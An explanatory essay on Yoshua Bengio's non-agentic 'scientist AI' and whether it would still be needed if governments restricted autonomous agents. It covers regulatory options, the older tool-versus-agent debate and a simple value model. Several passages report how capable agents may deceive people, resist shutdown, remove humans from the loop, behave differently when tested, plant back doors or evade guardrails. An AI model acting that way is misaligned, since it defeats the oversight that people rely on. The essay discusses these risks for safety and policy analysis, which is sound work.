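# Would scientist AI still be needed if governments could restrict autonomous AI agents?

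## What scientist AI is and what restricting agents would mean

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain data and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own and no power to act. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped found modern deep learning, leads the work on it. He offers it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal with little human direction. The leading AI companies are competing to build agents, and Bengio is one of many researchers who fear that humans could lose control of the most capable ones, perhaps irreversibly.

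Governments could also respond to the same danger by restricting agents, meaning they would set a binding national or international limit on building or running agents above some level of capability. Bengio has argued for that as well. Whether scientist AI would still be needed under such a limit depends on what the design can do and which systems the limit would forbid.

### A system that predicts and does not act

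*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger of agents to how developers train them. Today's models first learn to continue human-written text, and they may pick up human patterns of self-protection and deceit from it. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for results. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any result, so a capable agent may come to pursue both even if no developer intended it.

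The proposed system has two parts. The world model generates theories that would account for a body of observations, each theory being a set of cause-and-effect relations stated in ordinary or formal language. It keeps many theories in play at once and gives each a probability, which rises with the theory's fit to the data and falls with its length. Ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior probability (its weight before any evidence comes in) by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The inference machine then answers questions. Given a question X and a candidate answer Y, it returns the probability of Y, averaged over the theories. In simplified form, with D for the data and T for a theory:

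P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

Suppose that two theories of a disease fit the evidence equally well, and that a drug has a 90 per cent chance of working on one theory and a 30 per cent chance on the other. A scientist AI would average over the two theories and answer 60 per cent. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a tie like this to show that the system, unlike an agent, has no drive to run the experiment that would decide between the theories.

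No computer can carry out the full sum for realistic problems, so a neural network approximates it. The network keeps no memory between questions, so it lacks the lasting internal state that an agent uses to maintain a goal.

The training data also differ from a chatbot's. In a step called contextualization, developers would rewrite ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is false, although it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The system would then estimate whether the claim itself is true. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a system trained this way would learn something about the people making them but would not have to change its estimate of the Earth's shape. LawZero, the nonprofit through which Bengio pursues the project, calls the component that estimates probabilities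 the predictor. A second component proposes hypotheses and arguments, which the predictor scores.

The claim that such a system is not an agent depends on dividing agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A chess robot can move pieces, for example, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs all three to pose a danger of humans losing control of it, and that removing any one would therefore remove most of that danger.

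Scientist AI is designed to keep intelligence while limiting affordances, the actions available to a system, and removing goal-directedness. It can only output probabilities, and since each well-formed question has one correct value under the training objective, the system in principle has no choice in what to answer. The designers aim to eliminate goal-directedness altogether by fitting the network to a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for an effect on the world. Either measure might be enough alone, but they use both because either could turn out to be incomplete.

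They acknowledge an obvious gap, which is that even a pure question-answerer has some influence because people act on its predictions. A published election forecast, for example, can shift the election. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a related method for training, in which the system estimates an event's probability supposing that it gives a particular answer. They concede that evaluating such suppositions accurately is still an open problem.

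The 2025 paper describes three uses, one of which is as a research tool for scientists. The system would supply competing theories, and a companion network would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the cycle. Bengio and colleagues take this as evidence that discovery does not require agents, and they cite protein-structure prediction as a case where a narrow system without agency has already produced results.

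Scientist AI could also work as a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if it is too risky. Because safety rules are always somewhat vague, the guardrail would first consider the plausible readings of a rule, then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and compare that probability with a set threshold. The guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. A small predictor is therefore not enough for the strongest agents, and guardrail developers have to keep pace with agent developers.

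The remaining use is research on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Researchers would ask scientist AI whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. If they asked an agent they did not trust, it might give them code with a hidden back door.

Restricting agents would affect some of these uses more than others. A laboratory can use a predictor to look for a drug whether or not agents exist. A guardrail is useful only where somebody is running an agent, and research on safe superintelligence is useful only if somebody intends to build a superintelligence someday.

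### What LawZero claims to have proved

LawZero launched in June 2025. The following January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin", and he has since credited the change mainly to mathematical work. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published that work in July 2026 as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central result concerns the chance that training, by bad luck or hidden pressure, yields a dangerous predictor. The paper defines a predictor as dangerous if, even with a guardrail filtering its answers, it would cause some specified serious harm with a probability above a set threshold.

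The argument starts by sorting all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each one departs from the honest probabilities. Within each band, some fraction of the predictors that a random initialization could produce would be dangerous. Call the largest of these fractions R. Training does not draw at random, however, and might favour the dangerous ones, so let C be the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band. After training, then, the dangerous share of any band is at most C times R, and averaging over the bands cannot lift it higher:

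P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

As a made-up example, if one in a million predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training raises that share no more than a hundredfold, the risk is at most one in ten thousand.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small. R should be small because a single slip would not cause the harms in question. A predictor would typically have to understate danger across many separate queries in a mutually consistent way, and very few randomly initialized networks would do that. C should be small because of a property of training called consequence invariance, which means that no training signal ever depends on what an answer went on to cause in the world. This rules out rewarding the predictor for good effects or choosing between saved versions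 of it by how well each performed after release. Without a signal from consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlation. Both reasons are plausible, but Bengio and colleagues argue for them without measuring either factor on a trained system.

The full case needs four conditions to hold together. The dangerous fraction must start out tiny, and training must not greatly enrich it in any band. Training must also be consequence-invariant. Finally, the people who choose the prior and collect the data must do so neutrally, because someone who engineered either could steer the predictor toward harmful answers even if the other three conditions held. This last condition is as much institutional as mathematical, because outsiders can rely on it only by trusting or inspecting whoever assembled the data.

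Even if all four hold, the guarantee covers only hidden goals that arise within the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse by people, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or the safety of any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. It is also limited by what the available data can reveal, so even a perfectly honest predictor could miss a hazard that leaves no trace in the data.

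Nobody has yet built scientist AI at the scale of the most capable commercial models. The July paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm for it. LawZero describes its work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

Money is one obstacle. According to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*, a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought LawZero's total funding to $35 million, with the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the other donors. The total was still about $35 million when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026. Bengio hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, and he estimated that a true frontier-scale model would cost billions.

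The gap is easier to close than the ratio suggests, because the design reuses most existing data and techniques and mainly changes the training objective and the format of the data, so a large company could adopt it without starting from scratch. Bengio told Wiblin that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. He plans to build a guardrail first and an agentic version later.

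### What governments could restrict

Legislators who want to forbid dangerous agents must decide whether to limit training, deployment, autonomy or capability. The choice affects how well a restriction works and whether it also covers scientist AI.

A limit on training governs what developers may build, usually based on the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is a mild example, since developers of models above it have extra duties, but the models are not banned. The main advantage of this approach is that regulators can estimate compute before a model exists. But a hard cap would stop large predictors as well as large agents, because both need the same chips.

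A deployment limit lets developers build a system but controls its release or use, for instance by requiring a licence before the system may operate outside the laboratory. Once a dangerous agent exists, someone may steal it, or its developer may run it in secret.

Legislators could instead limit how far a system may act without human approval. The paper *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Such a rule would not restrict a predictor, so it is the option most compatible with scientist AI. It is also hard to enforce, because autonomy often depends on the software around a model. The same network can answer questions in one product and pursue a goal unattended in another, where a program executes its outputs and feeds them back to it.

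A capability limit would ban systems that can do certain things, such as break into well-defended computer networks, regardless of how developers built them. This comes closest to targeting the actual danger, but regulators would have to test what each system can do, and Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

That last difficulty is the starting point for the best-known proposal to ban dangerous agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, addresses "long-term planning agents", which choose their actions to achieve a goal over a long horizon. Bengio wrote it with Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. The central case is a reinforcement-learning agent that plans better than humans do. Its developers give it the objective of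 maximizing reward and keep the power to withhold that reward. A good enough planner would see that its reward is safer if humans can no longer interfere, so it has an incentive to remove them from the loop. According to Cohen and colleagues, long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

Testing does not help much with agents like these. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is itself dangerous. If the test gives no such opportunity and the agent can tell, good behaviour proves little. The press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024) describes these as systems "that cannot be safely tested" and concludes that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The prohibition would therefore apply before any decision about release.

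Regulators would then need some way to recognize a forbidden agent before it exists. Cohen and colleagues call for mandatory reporting and production controls, including stringent limits on the resources needed to build such an agent. *Position* interprets this as identifying forbidden agents by the compute needed to make them. In effect, a regulator would ask whether a project's system is meant to plan toward a goal over a long horizon and whether its developer has enough resources to make such a planner dangerous, and neither question requires running the system.

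The scheme thus combines a limit on training resources, used as a proxy for capability, with a test of what kind of system is being built. The ban would not cover a predictor that pursues no goal, but its developers would probably still be subject to the controls, because enough compute for a frontier-scale predictor would also be enough for a forbidden agent, and because a user might turn the predictor into an agent.

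Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws a similar boundary and says more about what should lie on the permitted side. Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to stop developers from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the most able humans. He proposes four measures:

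- standardized accounting of the compute that developers use to train and run AI;
- hard caps on that compute, written into law and backed by security features in the chips themselves;
- strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, with safe harbours for more limited ones;
- regulation in tiers, under which the most capable systems need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops them.

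Developers can also gain capability by using more compute when a model runs, which a limit on training alone would not prevent. Capping operation as well closes that gap. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, but he believes the political will is missing.

Alongside the prohibition, he proposes a programme for what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it avoids the full combination. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of the essay's ninth chapter, argues that stopping AGI doesn't mean giving up the promise of AI. Tools could speed up medicine and science, and might help people govern more powerful AI.

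Scientist AI would seem to qualify, because it is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Liability and safe harbours in this scheme depend on the kind of system a developer builds, but the caps on computation apply to every kind, so they could still restrict a frontier-scale predictor unless regulators made an exception.

Bengio has thus endorsed both a ban on the most dangerous agents and a plan for building an alternative, and Aguirre's programme also allows for both. Critics can object that scientist AI is unnecessary if governments can make a restriction work, because nobody will build the dangerous agents, and useless if they cannot, because developers who want those agents will build them whatever the alternative.

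## The dilemma as an argument and the assumptions it needs

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Either a working restriction on agents will be in force, or it will not.
2. If it is in force, nobody will build the dangerous agents, whether or not scientist AI exists.
3. If it is not in force, somebody will build them, whether or not scientist AI exists.
4. Therefore scientist AI is unnecessary.

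The conclusion does not follow yet. The premises show only that, with a restriction or without one, scientist AI makes no difference to whether somebody builds dangerous agents. It could fail to make that difference and still be worth having. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add three assumptions:

- scientist AI adds nothing of value where a restriction works;
- it adds nothing of value where a restriction fails;
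- it does not change the chance of getting a working restriction.

With these assumptions the argument is valid, but it fails if a critic drops any of them. For example, if a restriction works, there are no dangerous agents for a predictor to displace, but patients still gain when a laboratory uses the predictor to find a cancer drug. If a restriction fails, a guardrail still does some good by blocking some of the harmful actions that agents would have taken.

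The easiest assumption to overlook is that building scientist AI would not change the chance that governments restrict agents. A student who reasoned this way would not revise for an exam, because revising is unnecessary if she is going to pass and useless if she is going to fail. She would be forgetting that revising affects whether she passes. Similarly, if scientist AI made governments more willing to restrict agents, it would be valuable even if nobody used it for anything else.

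Another problem is that the objection is usually worded in terms of whether governments *can* restrict agents. A government may be able to do so and choose not to. Anthony Aguirre describes roughly this situation when he says that enforcement is feasible but the political will is missing. The first premise above is therefore about whether a restriction will be in force.

The argument also depends on what it means for a restriction to "work". If a restriction works only when it stops every dangerous project, then one that stops nine in ten has failed, and the critic must claim that scientist AI would add nothing even in that case. If a restriction that stops nine in ten also counts as working, the second premise is false, because somebody still builds a dangerous agent.

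### The older debate about tools and oracles

The parts of the dilemma are older than scientist AI. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In passages that the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky explains that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person. Others call an AI that only answers questions an "oracle".

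Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, responded in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. His main objection was that nobody knew how to build and operate a safe oracle either. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool could find might be to use the tool itself as an agent, since a capable AI may be the most effective resource its owner has. These objections are about whether a tool is safe, so they might be good reasons not to build scientist AI, but they are not reasons to think it would be redundant.

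Gwern's 2016 essay makes the competitive objection, partly on the grounds that human review limits speed. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, better software can never make the trading system more than twice as fast. Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how much computation to spend on each problem. A short proof supports this. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern concludes that a world that relied on tools would be highly unstable, since anyone who switched to agents would gain an advantage.

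This is good support for the premise that agents will appear if nothing stops them, but much weaker support for the assumption that a tool adds nothing once they have appeared. The proof compares performance, but the reason to use a predictor as a guardrail is that people may be unable to trust an agent's own account of what its actions will do. The competitive argument is also much weaker where a restriction works, because the better-performing product is no longer available. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain.

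Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered the competitive objection in *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research* (2019), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He marked his argument as low confidence. In 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and certainly does not reflect his current thinking. In the note he did not specify which parts he rejects, so the post is useful for its argument but not as a guide to his present views.

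According to the objection Byrnes describes, a safe oracle would not remove the economic incentive to build agents, so society would still have to agree never to build them. He thought this was backwards, because safe agents face the same problem. An agent that limits its own impact will achieve less than one that does not. Whatever safe design people find, somebody will be tempted by a more powerful and less safe one, so society must enforce a stopping point somewhere. Byrnes proposed stopping at oracles, which could already help people develop new technology and think more clearly about their decisions. If an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one or design a safe agent.

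He also thought that society could more easily limit itself to building oracles than to building safe agents. A rogue employee might turn a safe agent into a dangerous one just by removing the code that makes it ask for permission. Converting an oracle would take more work, although Byrnes admitted that it would probably not be very hard. Outside auditors might also be able to check whether general AI systems follow a rule that they may only output pixels onto a screen. A rule limiting an agent's impact would be much harder to define, let alone enforce.

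Byrnes claimed only that his rule would be less hard to enforce than the alternatives. He would have allowed narrow robots and automated systems, but was unsure where to draw the line. He also assumed throughout that someone had already solved the technical problem of building honest oracles.

If Byrnes was right, an oracle has value when agents are restricted and makes the restriction easier to keep, which contradicts two of the dilemma's assumptions. But the dilemma depends on comparing a ban on agents in a world with oracles to the same ban in a world without them, and Byrnes instead compared stopping at oracles with stopping at safe agents.

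One commenter doubted that any such line would hold. The commenter argued that a government or company that had profited from each upgrade to its AI would insist that the next upgrade was still narrow AI, and that since no clear boundary separates narrow from general AI, regulators who cannot restrict one cannot restrict the other. Byrnes accepted that his argument would be moot if both coordination problems were impossible to solve. The dilemma is strongest if no restriction will ever work, because then it does not matter which restriction would be easiest to keep, and scientist AI can be valuable only for what it does in a world full of agents. Another commenter was more hopeful and, like Aguirre, pointed out that governments could track who buys advanced chips.

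### Whether keeping AI a tool is easier than not building it

In a later LessWrong exchange about how likely a restriction is, under the post *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy*, one commenter likened keeping AI a mere tool to keeping humanity from building AI. The commenter argued that both are technically possible but fail for the same nontechnical reasons. It would therefore be especially hard to defend the view that nobody can pause AI but everybody can agree to keep it a tool. If that is right, people who offer a safe alternative in the hope of avoiding a difficult ban will still need a ban that is about as difficult to get.

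According to one reply, limiting AI to tools could be temporary. People might use the tools to solve the safety problems of agents, then lift the limit. A temporary limit would require a fairly small group of leading developers to cooperate for a while, whereas a permanent one would require everyone to cooperate indefinitely. But the small group is enough only while it is well ahead of the rest, since a limit that binds only the leaders gives others time to catch up.

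Another comment countered that a sensible pause would be temporary too, and would be easier to keep because it would stop developers further from dangerous capabilities, where it is clearer whether somebody has overstepped. The exchange ended with agreement that a pause is the clearer line, but with the suggestion that a full pause would have to last longer, presumably because nobody would have advanced tools to help with safety research.

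Permitting tools may therefore shorten the time a restriction has to hold, but it may also make violations harder to recognize. The commenters gave no evidence about which effect is larger, but they did show that permitting tools could hurt a restriction. The dilemma ignores both this possibility and the possibility that scientist AI would help.

### Who makes the argument against scientist AI

No published author appears to have stated the full dilemma against scientist AI, though critics have argued for parts of it, usually while making another point. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the design would be unsafe and would always lag behind AI that can explore, because an AI often has to act on the world to learn what causes what. This supports the claim that scientist AI would not displace agents, but the post does not discuss what would happen if governments restricted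 agents.

In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, commenters mainly criticized the distinction between agents and other systems. One noted that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. If so little separates predictors from agents, regulators may struggle to ban agents while permitting predictors. This is a problem for the restriction, but it leaves open whether predictors would be useful under one.

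A comment on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post presenting Wiblin's interview with Bengio, comes closest to stating the full dilemma. The commenter predicted that if nobody curbed the dangerous projects, a few careful people would ask a scientist AI whether their safety plan was doomed, and would stop if the answer was yes. Many others would skip that question and ask how to build superintelligence. Still others would build it despite a high predicted chance of disaster, to do so before reckless people did.

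This is a strong argument that an honest predictor might change little without a restriction. But a commenter in the same thread thought scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first, because developers could then work on it carefully. The commenter still expected scientist AI to end with everyone dead, but thought it was a better starting point. On this view, a restriction makes scientist AI more useful, the opposite of what the dilemma assumes.

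Bengio raised part of the problem himself when he told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents, and asked how a predictor without goals helps with that. His answer was LawZero's plan to build a guardrail first and an agent later. That agent would not escape the dilemma, because a restriction on agents might well cover it too. Bengio also said that technical safety is not enough without international agreements.

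In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reject the assumption that scientist AI would not affect the politics of restricting AI. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on global regulation if they have a safer way to get many of AI's benefits, but they do not test this claim. They also expect regulations and treaties to reduce the danger of a rogue superintelligence but never remove it entirely, so they do not plan for a world in which a restriction works perfectly.

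### What scientist AI is worth with and without a restriction

A short formula brings these disagreements together. It needs five quantities:

- q is the chance of a working restriction if nobody builds scientist AI.
- q' is the chance of a working restriction if somebody does.
- D is the difference in value between a world with a working restriction and a world without one, before counting anything that scientist AI adds.
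- b₁ is the value that scientist AI adds under a working restriction.
- b₂ is the value that it adds without one.

Take the unrestricted world without scientist AI as the zero point. If nobody builds scientist AI, the expected value is then q × D. If somebody builds it, the expected value is q' × (D + b₁) + (1 − q') × b₂. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of scientist AI before its cost:

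Value = (q' − q) × D + q' × b₁ + (1 − q') × b₂

The first term is the political effect, and the other two are the expected benefits with and without a restriction. In the dilemma, all three terms are zero. A critic could also reach a total of zero if a harm in one term cancelled a benefit in another, but would need to argue for the sizes of both.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose scientist AI raises the chance of a working restriction from 20 to 25 per cent. Let D be 100, b₁ be 4 and b₂ be 1. The value is then 5 + 1 + 0.75 = 6.75, on a scale where a working restriction is worth 100. The table shows how far each input would have to fall, with the others unchanged, before the value turned negative.

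| Input | Invented value | Term it produces | Total turns negative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a restriction with scientist AI (q') | 0.25, up from 0.20 | 5 | q' falls below about 0.184 |
| Benefit under a restriction (b₁) | 4 | 1 | b₁ falls below −23 |
| Benefit without a restriction (b₂) | 1 | 0.75 | b₂ falls below −8 |

For b₁ to fall below −23, scientist AI would have to do enough harm under a restriction to undo nearly a quarter of what the restriction achieves. The result is more sensitive to scientist AI's effect on the chance of a restriction. In this example, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth about as much as all the benefits scientist AI is expected to deliver under a restriction. If scientist AI lowered the chance by about 1.6 points from the original 20 per cent, instead of raising it, the loss would cancel all its other expected benefits.

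Any of the terms could be negative, and *LLMs as a planning overhang* gives a reason why b₂ might be. People once expected early agents to be poor planners with little influence on the world, which would have given everyone time to learn from their mistakes. An agent that can consult an excellent forecasting and planning tool does not have that weakness. The tool might help people less than it helps the agent, because people can already plan at a human level. The post discusses banning agents and promoting tools, but predicts that people would build agents anyway. It therefore suggests that speeding up agents and slowing down the tools might be better. That inference depends heavily on the ban failing, and it applies less clearly to a guardrail than to a planning tool that the agent can query freely.

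Analysts should count harm to the restriction itself in q' and not again in b₁. Suppose an evader uses a predictor to build a forbidden agent, and the restriction collapses and leaves the world no better than if there had been no restriction. In the example, scientist AI would do more harm than good only if this happened to more than about one in four of the restrictions that would otherwise have held. If scientist AI had no political benefit, about one in thirteen would be enough. Analysts therefore have to weigh the danger of a predictor becoming a forbidden agent against the hope that it would help governments agree.

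Nobody knows the true figures. There is no record of past restrictions on highly capable agents from which to estimate q. The difference between q and q' is even harder to estimate, because we can observe only what happens with scientist AI or what happens without it. D depends on how dangerous unrestricted agents would be and on how much people would lose by giving up the agents' benefits. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10 per cent, but those are opinions, not measurements. Nobody can measure b₁ and b₂ yet, because no full-scale scientist AI exists.

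The formula also has only two outcomes, so it cannot represent partial enforcement. An analyst could add a third, in which a restriction stops most dangerous projects, and estimate its probability and what scientist AI would add there. The analysis also has to include cost, because even a positive total may not justify the project if the same money and researchers would achieve more elsewhere, for instance in direct work on a restriction.

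Even without reliable figures, the formula shows which disagreements matter. Someone who is sure that governments will restrict agents successfully, whatever LawZero does, can set q and q' to 1, which leaves only b₁. Someone who is sure that governments will fail can set both to 0, which leaves only b₂. Between those extremes, a critic who shows that scientist AI would not speed up medicine during a restriction has ruled out only b₁. The critic still has to show that it would not help governments agree to the restriction or make unrestricted agents safer.

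## What non-agentic AI can deliver while agents are restricted

In the formula above, b₁ is the value that scientist AI adds while a restriction works. Scientist AI could still be useful then, because people want AI for more than protection from other AI, including for help curing diseases. The dilemma sets b₁ at zero because it considers only the need for an alternative to dangerous agents. Whether b₁ is above zero depends on how much useful work a system can do without acting on its own, and how much of that work other lawful software would do anyway. Scientific research is the natural test because it is the use that depends least on anyone running an agent.

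### A research cycle in which people do the acting

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, scientist AI suggests theories and experiments, people run the experiments, and the results change the probabilities of the theories. Choosing an experiment looks like the step that would need an agent, since it means deciding what to do next. The design replaces that decision with a calculation of expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that an experiment will remove on average. Uncertainty here is measurable in bits. Two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty, and a theory known to be true leaves none. If one of two theories has probability p, the uncertainty is:

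H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An experiment's expected information gain is the average amount by which it would reduce uncertainty, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

In the earlier example, two theories of a disease are equally likely. A drug has a 90 per cent chance of working if theory A is true and a 30 per cent chance if theory B is true. Suppose researchers can either give the drug to one patient or test one patient for a blood marker, which 60 per cent of patients would have under theory A and 50 per cent under theory B.

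| Experiment | Result | Chance of result | Probability of theory A afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Patient recovers | 60% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Give the drug | Patient does not recover | 40% | 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
| Test for the marker | Marker present | 55% | 54.5% | 0.994 bits |
| Test for the marker | Marker absent | 45% | 44.4% | 0.991 bits |

The drug trial would reduce uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.70 bits on average, an expected gain of 0.30 bits. The expected gain from the marker test is only about 0.007 bits, because both theories predict nearly the same result. The drug trial is about forty times as informative.

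There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to propose experiments, each with a probability that rises with its expected information gain. Another network would estimate that gain, and it could learn from imaginary experiments. The system would pick an experiment, pick a theory according to its probability, and then pick a result that the theory makes likely. It would divide the chance of that result under the chosen theory by its chance overall. In the example, recovery has a 90 per cent chance under theory A and a 60 per cent chance overall, so the ratio is 1.5. The average logarithm of such ratios equals the expected information gain, so the network can learn to estimate it before anyone has treated a patient.

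The calculation leaves out two things that a good scientist would consider. The first is the cost and danger of an experiment, which is why the designers would also use scientist AI as a guardrail to screen out harmful or unethical proposals. The second is the possibility that the true explanation is not among the theories the system has generated. In that case, an experiment can have a high expected gain and still only distinguish between wrong theories.

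Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts optimal experiment design as a kind of agency because the system influences which data it will learn from. Scientist AI would be slightly agentic by that standard, but the law need not use the same standard. A rule about what systems may do unattended would not cover scientist AI if a person ran every experiment, although it might cover the same software if it were connected to a robotic laboratory.

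### Which benefits need an agent

Many of AI's benefits come as answers to questions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A weather model produces a forecast from current atmospheric measurements. A diagnostic system could estimate the probability of each disease from symptoms and test results, leaving treatment to a doctor. Gwern describes a system that classifies chemical structures as likely or unlikely drugs, while doctors run the trials. None of these tasks requires the system to plan or act, though that alone does not show that scientist AI would do them well.

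Other benefits come from work that takes many steps. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, says that scientific agents, unlike assistants, can break a complex objective into smaller tasks and carry them out over a longer period. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents that search databases, write analysis software and correct their own errors. One example is AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms by generating many candidates, keeping those that score highest and producing new ones from them, all without supervision. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight.

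People could do some of this work with a question-answering system, but more slowly. A biologist can ask for a script, run it, and ask again if it fails. AlphaEvolve is harder to replace because no human team could test candidates at the same scale.

The loss to science also depends on the kind of restriction. The ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 applies only to long-term planning agents capable enough to be dangerous, so today's scientific agents might well remain legal. But a limit on all unattended action would forbid many of them.

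### What agents have added to science so far

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is the best-documented scientific agent. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of agents built on the Gemini language model proposes hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to look for approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists reviewed thirty of its top-ranked suggestions, and the team tested five in the laboratory, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells.

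The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. One of the three it tested, KIRA6, showed a clear effect and was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-leukaemia comparison cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to KIRA6 than the comparison cells were, so the result is promising only for some forms of the disease.

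Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two candidate drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells and neither of Peltz's did. In another test, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. His team had worked on the problem for most of a decade and had not published its answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the correct one first.

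These checks provide real but limited evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake an idea worth testing for a broader discovery. Gottweis and colleagues give a similar caution about their own results, since a drug that inhibits cells in a dish may still fail in patients. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that succeeded in their cell tests, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease instead.

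A question-answering system could plausibly have done much of this, because Co-Scientist produced a ranked list of ideas, and people chose which to test and ran the experiments. The agents' internal work did help; for example, web search kept the reviewing agent from accepting ideas that seemed new but were implausible. But the advantage over ordinary models was modest. When experts ranked the output of four systems on eleven research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and four equally good systems would average 2.5. In an automated comparison on fifteen goals, some newer reasoning models were competitive with far less computation.

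Mathematics gives stronger evidence that a system can contribute by answering questions. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and one fixed procedure produced most of the results. The average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so they do not represent 722 separate solved problems.

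OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many proofs, written in the language Lean. The company acknowledges that some of the proofs without such a version may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the procedure.

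However, the task itself doesn't need an agent, since the input is a problem and the output is a proof. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. The mathematicians co-authored the resulting papers, so the model did not do all the work.

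Both cases concern how people used a model rather than how developers trained it. Developers train today's leading models partly with reinforcement learning, the goal-seeking method that scientist AI is designed to avoid. Mathematicians can get proofs from a chat model without running an autonomous agent, but a system trained only to predict might not find the same proofs.

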